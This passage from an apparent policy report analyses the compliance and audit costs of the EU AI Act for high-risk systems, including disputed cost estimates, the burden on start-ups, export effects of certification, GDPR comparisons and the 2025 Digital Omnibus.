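| Firm of 100 people without a quality management system | €193,000 to €330,050, then €71,400 a year | Building the system, having it audited and assessing one product |
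| The same firm with an existing system | €117,750 to €174,800, then €71,400 a year | Upgrading the system, having it audited and assessing one product |

The estimates for whole firms show how much of the cost of compliance comes from audits. Outside assessors would receive between €68,100 and €105,150 of the initial sum, which is about a third of the total for a firm that starts from nothing and nearly 60% for one that upgrades. In later years, only €9,000 of the €71,400 goes to the auditor, and the rest pays for an employee who keeps the system up to date. So if the Commission extended outside assessment to CV screeners, a small vendor might pay €70,000 to €105,000 more for its first product, but it would face most of its compliance costs even without an auditor. Between a third and a half of the extra sum is for an information-security audit, which, according to the study, was likely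 to become best practice.

These figures mostly come from one person, Koen Cobbaert, a health-software specialist at Philips who drew on his experience with medical devices. Six of the 11 people who answered a survey at the study's workshop found them the most realistic. The figures exclude the sales a firm loses while waiting for a certificate, which could matter more to a start-up than the fee.

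A notified body's review costs €3,000 to €7,500 at €400 an hour. At the same rate, the 20 auditor-days needed to audit the CV screener described earlier cost €60,000.

### The disputed assumptions

In July 2021, the Center for Data Innovation, a US think tank, estimated that the AI Act would cost Europe's economy more than €30 billion by 2025. ITIF (2021), its parent organisation, added that the estimate left out harder-to-measure losses, such as lost investment in start-ups. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (CEPS, 2021), a reply from the study's team, said the think tank had probably multiplied the study's 17% figure by all expected AI investment. The arithmetic supports this explanation, since the study's higher forecast of EU investment for 2021 to 2025 adds up to €182 billion, and 17.2% of that is €31 billion.

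That calculation assumes that every AI system in Europe is high-risk and that no developer already meets any of the requirements. The study assumed that 10% of systems were high-risk, which would reduce the total to €3.1 billion.

The assumption that 10% of AI systems are high-risk is itself weak. In *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*, Voss (2022) asked the European Parliament to commission a substitute assessment because the Act defined high-risk systems so broadly. Germany's appliedAI initiative examined 106 business systems in 2023, classed 18% as high-risk and could not decide about another 40%. The five-year total would be €5.6 billion at 18%, or €18 billion if all the undecided systems were also high-risk. In a later classification study, *Risky Business Safe Bets*, the appliedAI Institute still asks the EU to revisit its assumption.

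The other dispute concerns quality management systems. Commission staff said that most companies making AI systems already had one, so counting its cost would be "misleading", according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021). Tech Monitor reports that the Commission similarly dismissed the think tank's claim that a small business might pay up to €400,000 as a "truly exceptional case". This is convincing for makers of medical devices, who need such a system under existing law, but much less so for a start-up selling recruitment software. Renda and colleagues themselves thought small firms less likely to have one. The Commission's own Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of impact assessments, gave the draft a negative opinion before accepting a revised version in March 2021.

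Later estimates are higher, but they are not measurements either. In *Making digital regulation work*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) expect technical standards to become a barrier to market entry, particularly for start-ups. An OECD summary of the paper puts the cost of following the standards at about €200,000 or more a year for smaller firms. Kilian sits on the board of the German AI Association, whose members would pay this cost, and runs CertifAI, a testing company that might receive some of the money.

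The highest figures come from *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026), whose author heads DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies. The article puts the initial cost for a 50-person firm that makes an AI tool for machines or medical devices at €320,000 to €600,000. It cites the 2021 study for the lower figure, but that figure matches the study's highest estimate for a firm of that size with no quality management system. The study's range for a firm that has one, as medical-device makers do, was €159,000 to €202,000, including the first year's running costs. The upper figure seems to be the sum of three amounts from a German survey, at least one of which is an annual cost. The article does not explain the €31 billion in its title, which matches the think tank's disputed total from 2021.

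Better evidence supports the view that delays have made compliance more expensive. According to a briefing by the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026), the lack of standards, authorities and assessors created a heavier burden than the EU had anticipated. A company without a standard to follow has to pay lawyers to guess what an assessor will accept.

### One fixed cost, two companies

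The cost of an audit depends more on the product than on its sales, so small firms bear the largest cost relative to their size. Renda and colleagues assumed that half of most set-up and audit costs are fixed and half grow with the number of employees. By their formula, a firm of ten people without a quality management system would pay between €177,000 and €252,000 in its first year, or roughly €18,000 to €25,000 per employee. A firm of 100 would pay between €264,000 and €401,000, or roughly €2,600 to €4,000 per employee.

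The burden looks lighter for an established company. Intellera's *The AI Act* (2022) modelled an AI provider with 150 staff, revenue of €23.2 million and an AI research budget of €3.4 million. The study's highest estimate of initial costs, €330,050, would be 1.4% of the company's revenue but nearly a tenth of its AI research budget.

Remedies can be tested on an invented example in which the audit of a CV screener costs €60,000, with €20,000 each for preparing the evidence, the auditor's review and testing. A start-up makes €600,000 a year in sales from its screener, and a large firm makes €60 million a year from a similar product. The audit costs the start-up 10% of its annual sales and the large firm 0.1%.

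| Remedy | Start-up pays | Share of sales | Large firm pays | Share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €60,000 | 10% | €60,000 | 0.1% |
| Shared test data, which cut testing to €8,000 | €48,000 | 8% | €48,000 | 0.08% |
| Certificate for the underlying language model, which saves a quarter of the review and half the testing | €45,000 | 7.5% | €45,000 | 0.075% |
| Subsidy for half a small firm's review and testing | €40,000 | 6.7% | €60,000 | 0.1% |
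| All three | €29,500 | 4.9% | €39,000 | 0.065% |

Shared testing and reused certificates make audits cheaper for everyone, but the start-up still pays a hundred times as much per euro of sales as the large firm. Only the subsidy narrows that gap, and none of the remedies reduces the cost of preparing evidence. Renda and colleagues expected competition to lower prices and make the difference between small and large firms very small in the long run. That seems too optimistic, because a lower price for both does not change the ratio between their costs per euro of sales. A levy proportional to sales would change that ratio.

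Each remedy has a weakness. Whoever runs a shared test set must keep part of it secret and replace it regularly. Giving €20,000 to each of 5,000 small vendors would cost €100 million. Participants in the study's workshop noted that Singapore already subsidises testing for small firms. They also suggested platforms on which small firms could share the cost of a quality management system.

Reusing a certificate depends on the company that made the original model. Renda and colleagues thought it cheapest for an upstream developer to get its own certificate and pass it on to businesses that build on its system. But if a customer retrains the system on its own data, an assessor must examine those data too, and a developer whose customers supply most of the data may see no advantage in getting a certificate. Requiring audits of widely used models would solve that problem more reliably than asking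 each start-up to negotiate with a far larger company.

Companies complain more about duplicate audits than about audits as such. *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups. The bank N26 estimated that the AI Act's conformity assessment overlapped by about 90% with what German banking rules already required. The medical-software company Tiplu wanted its existing notified body to extend its checklist, and said that separate assessments by other auditors would be extremely burdensome. Empion, a human resources company that expects the rules to affect it, called the requirements "by no means unfeasible" because good engineers document their work anyway. The companies volunteered to take part, so their views may not be typical, but they suggest that combining audits would help as much as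 weakening them.

### Whether certificates help exports

An audit could help a European vendor sell its products. Buyers who do not know the company might trust it more, and one certificate could replace separate checks in 27 countries. The software company SAP told Hacker and colleagues that it preferred one European law to 27 national ones.

The vendor of a CV screener will assess its own product and have no outside certificate to show buyers. Compulsory audits would provide one, but they would not give European vendors an advantage over American ones within Europe, because every seller there would need the same certificate. European vendors would benefit at home only by gaining customers who now avoid AI altogether. Abroad, the benefit would depend on whether foreign buyers cared about a European certificate.

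The nearest well-studied comparison is ISO 9000, a family of international standards for quality management. An outside certifier audits a company against one of them, ISO 9001, and the company can show the certificate to buyers anywhere. In a 2008 study of OECD countries' trade from 1995 to 2002, the economists Joseph Clougherty and Michał Grajek found that the spread of certificates increased exports from developing countries but had no effect in developed ones. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash, using data on 140 countries from 1994 to 2004, also found that certification was associated with higher exports, particularly for developing countries.

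That pattern fits signalling theory. A buyer learns more from a certificate for an unknown factory in a country with a poor reputation than from one for a German factory. By the same logic, a buyer would learn little from certificates for European AI companies, except perhaps young, unknown ones.

But Clougherty and Grajek reached a different conclusion in 2014, using methods better suited to separating cause from effect. They found that countries with many certificates, most of them European, gained the most, partly because the standard gave buyers and sellers a common language. For countries with few certificates, the cost of compliance made the standard a barrier to trade.

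AI audits under European law resemble ISO 9001 certification only in part. ISO 9001 is voluntary, so a certificate distinguishes the companies that have one, and the same certificate is recognised in most of the world. It also covers how a company is run rather than the products it makes. ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI, is closer to ISO 9001 than a certificate under the AI Act is. The studies therefore support the idea that Europe gains when other countries use the same standard, which is an argument for basing European audits on international standards as far as the Act allows.

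### What the GDPR did to firms and investment

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is one source of evidence on the burden of a broad digital law. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after GDPR took effect in May 2018. In an early version of their paper, the number of EU deals fell by about 18% relative to the United States. The study covers only the first months after the law took effect, when investors may have reacted to uncertainty that later faded.

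Rebecca Janßen and colleagues studied more than four million apps on Google's app store. They estimated that the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, led about a third of available apps to disappear and halved the number of new ones. They found a large loss to consumers because useful new apps never appeared, although some of the lost apps probably collected data that users would have preferred to keep private. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites initially used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers, and that the suppliers' market became 17% more concentrated, with Google gaining share. Using records from a cloud-computing company, Mert Demirer and colleagues found that European firms stored 26% less data than comparable American ones two years after the law took effect.

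This fits the fixed-cost example, in which a large company can absorb costs that a small one cannot. The AI Act could also cost an affected firm more than the GDPR did, according to the 2021 study's figures. Renda and colleagues cite an estimate of €33,000 to €49,500 for GDPR compliance in a company with 100 employees, compared with €264,000 or more for a high-risk AI product if the company has no quality management system.

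The GDPR is nonetheless only loosely comparable to mandatory audits. It applies to almost every business that handles personal data, whereas the high-risk rules cover particular uses. Much of its effect came from limiting what companies may do with data, and it does not make them hire an auditor before a sale. These studies do not show how investors would have responded to a law that kept the same duties and added an audit, or to one that replaced vague duties with a certificate companies could rely on. They are best read as a warning about uncertainty and fixed costs.

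### Foreign assessors and the spread of European rules

A notified body must be established in an EU member state. Article 39 of the AI Act makes an exception for assessors in countries that have an agreement with the EU, provided they meet the requirements for notified bodies or an equivalent standard. Under the Act's preamble, the Commission should pursue such agreements. An agreement with Japan would let a Japanese vendor have its product assessed at home for the European market and would ease the shortage of assessors. In return, a European testing company might be able to certify products for Japan.

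The exception may matter less than it appears, because a foreign testing company can set up a European subsidiary. BSI, a British company, obtained its AI accreditation in the Netherlands. Political disputes can also disrupt agreements. Switzerland's agreement with the EU stopped covering new medical devices in May 2021, during a wider dispute about their relations, and Swiss manufacturers had to appoint representatives inside the EU. An agreement with the United States would face a different obstacle, because the country has no federal AI assessment that Europe could recognise in exchange.

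European firms would gain more if other countries adopted Europe's rules. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect". It can happen when governments copy an EU law, or when companies follow the law worldwide because the European market is too large to leave and making separate versions of a product costs too much.

Companies can often split software into versions cheaply, which weakens the argument that EU rules change products sold elsewhere. Byrne, Suárez-Cetrulo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy AI and the EU AI Act*, report that some firms have explored offering a restricted version in the EU and a less restricted one elsewhere. They compare this with American news sites that blocked European readers after the GDPR. A quality management system is harder to split, because the same engineers usually build both versions. European audits are therefore more likely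 to change how foreign companies work than what they sell outside the EU.

Other governments have copied parts of the EU's AI Act, but not its outside assessments. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, has a category of "high-impact" AI that resembles the Act's high-risk category, but the law only encourages certification. Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in 2024 but postponed it before it took effect. The delay in Europe makes imitation less likely, because other governments have no results to judge the assessments by.

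### Who would earn the fees

The legal form of an audit largely determines who gets the work. Under product law, the work goes to notified bodies, and Europe has several large ones. SGS of Geneva and Bureau Veritas of Paris each had revenue of more than €6 billion in 2024, and Germany has DEKRA and several TÜV companies. Much of the work under the Digital Services Act went to the accountancy networks EY and KPMG and to FTI, an American consultancy. The best-known evaluator of frontier models, METR, is also American. A European legislator who wanted to favour European assessors would therefore probably choose product certification, whether or not it was the best way to find faults.

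These groups are already becoming less distinct. For example, DEKRA and the German branch of the accountancy firm PwC set up CertifAI with the city of Hamburg. The large accountancy networks consist of national partnerships, so much of the profit from a German audit stays in Germany even if the brand is global.

Some testing companies have hesitated to enter the market. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital simplification package* (2025) cites Team-NB's figure that only about 20 of 44 medical-device notified bodies planned to apply for designation under the AI Act. They may be right to hesitate. If a law required 10,000 audits a year at €60,000 each, the fees would total €600 million, less than a tenth of either large group's revenue. That would be a useful new line of business for existing companies but hardly a major industry. Byrne and colleagues expect a wider market in "compliance as a service",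 which includes consulting and software, but say that no independent data exist on the growth of trustworthy AI as a field.

Fees are also a poor measure of what Europe gains. When a Spanish start-up pays a German assessor, money moves from one European company to another, and Europe is better off only if the audit improves the product or helps to sell it. Fees from American and Asian vendors bring in income from abroad. But Renda and colleagues expected a shortage of assessors to push up prices in the early years, which would enrich auditors at the expense of European developers.

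### Draghi, the Omnibus and its critics

The most influential text for opponents of regulation has been Mario Draghi's September 2024 report to the Commission on European competitiveness. Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, argued that Europe was falling behind the United States mainly in advanced technology, and called for up to €800 billion of extra investment a year. Hacker and colleagues summarise his main aim as streamlining and harmonising existing laws. A year later, Draghi went further and proposed pausing the AI Act's high-risk rules until their drawbacks were better understood.

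In June 2025, DIGITALEUROPE asked that each high-risk requirement not apply until 12 months after the relevant standard appeared. It also wanted to abolish the public register of high-risk systems and move all products in Annex I to Section B, where AI requirements apply to a product only through its own sector's law. Bonefeld-Dahl added that there was no evidence of harm in sectors such as machinery and medical devices that would justify tight oversight.

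Bonefeld-Dahl's most concrete example is a factory where animals kept triggering the safety barriers at night. The manufacturer developed an AI camera that could tell animals from people, but abandoned the project after looking at the Act's requirements. The example shows that compliance costs can stop a useful product. But the law may still have been right to require evidence, because a camera that mistook a worker for an animal could leave a dangerous machine running.

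The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) adopted much of the case made by businesses, proposing to link the rules to the availability of standards and to extend relief for small firms to "small mid-caps". KIBV (2026), the German AI Association, welcomed that extension because companies that have just outgrown the small-business category face the same difficulties. The Commission expected its proposal to save between €297.2 million and €433.2 million. Eunews (2025) reports that simpler documentation and similar relief for smaller companies would account for at least €225 million a year. Even the higher total is only about 0.7% of the €66 billion that the 2021 study forecast for EU investment in AI in 2025.

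The Commission did not prepare an impact assessment, saying the changes were technical. The Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, called the savings estimates for the wider digital package "overly simplistic and one-sided" and warned that looser rules could entrench large foreign technology companies. The GDPR studies suggest that strict rules entrench them. Both can happen, because a duty restrains the largest companies if it applies only to them but protects them from smaller rivals if it applies to everyone.

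The final law gave business groups fixed later dates instead of a link to standards, and machinery was the main product group to move to Section B. Raposo (2026), a critic of the Act's demands on high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says that Brussels only gave itself more time. That is fair with regard to audits. The amendments let some assessors start sooner and combine applications, but they leave a start-up's fixed costs largely unchanged and leave open whether outsiders should ever examine a CV screener.

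The EU could still use the extra time to finish the standards, which would lower the cost of every assessment, and to run a trial with real products, which could replace the 2021 estimates with measured figures. But the delay puts companies that prepared early at a disadvantage. Empion had already validated its systems and built in safety tests, while a competitor that waited saved the expense and may now sell an untested product for another sixteen months.
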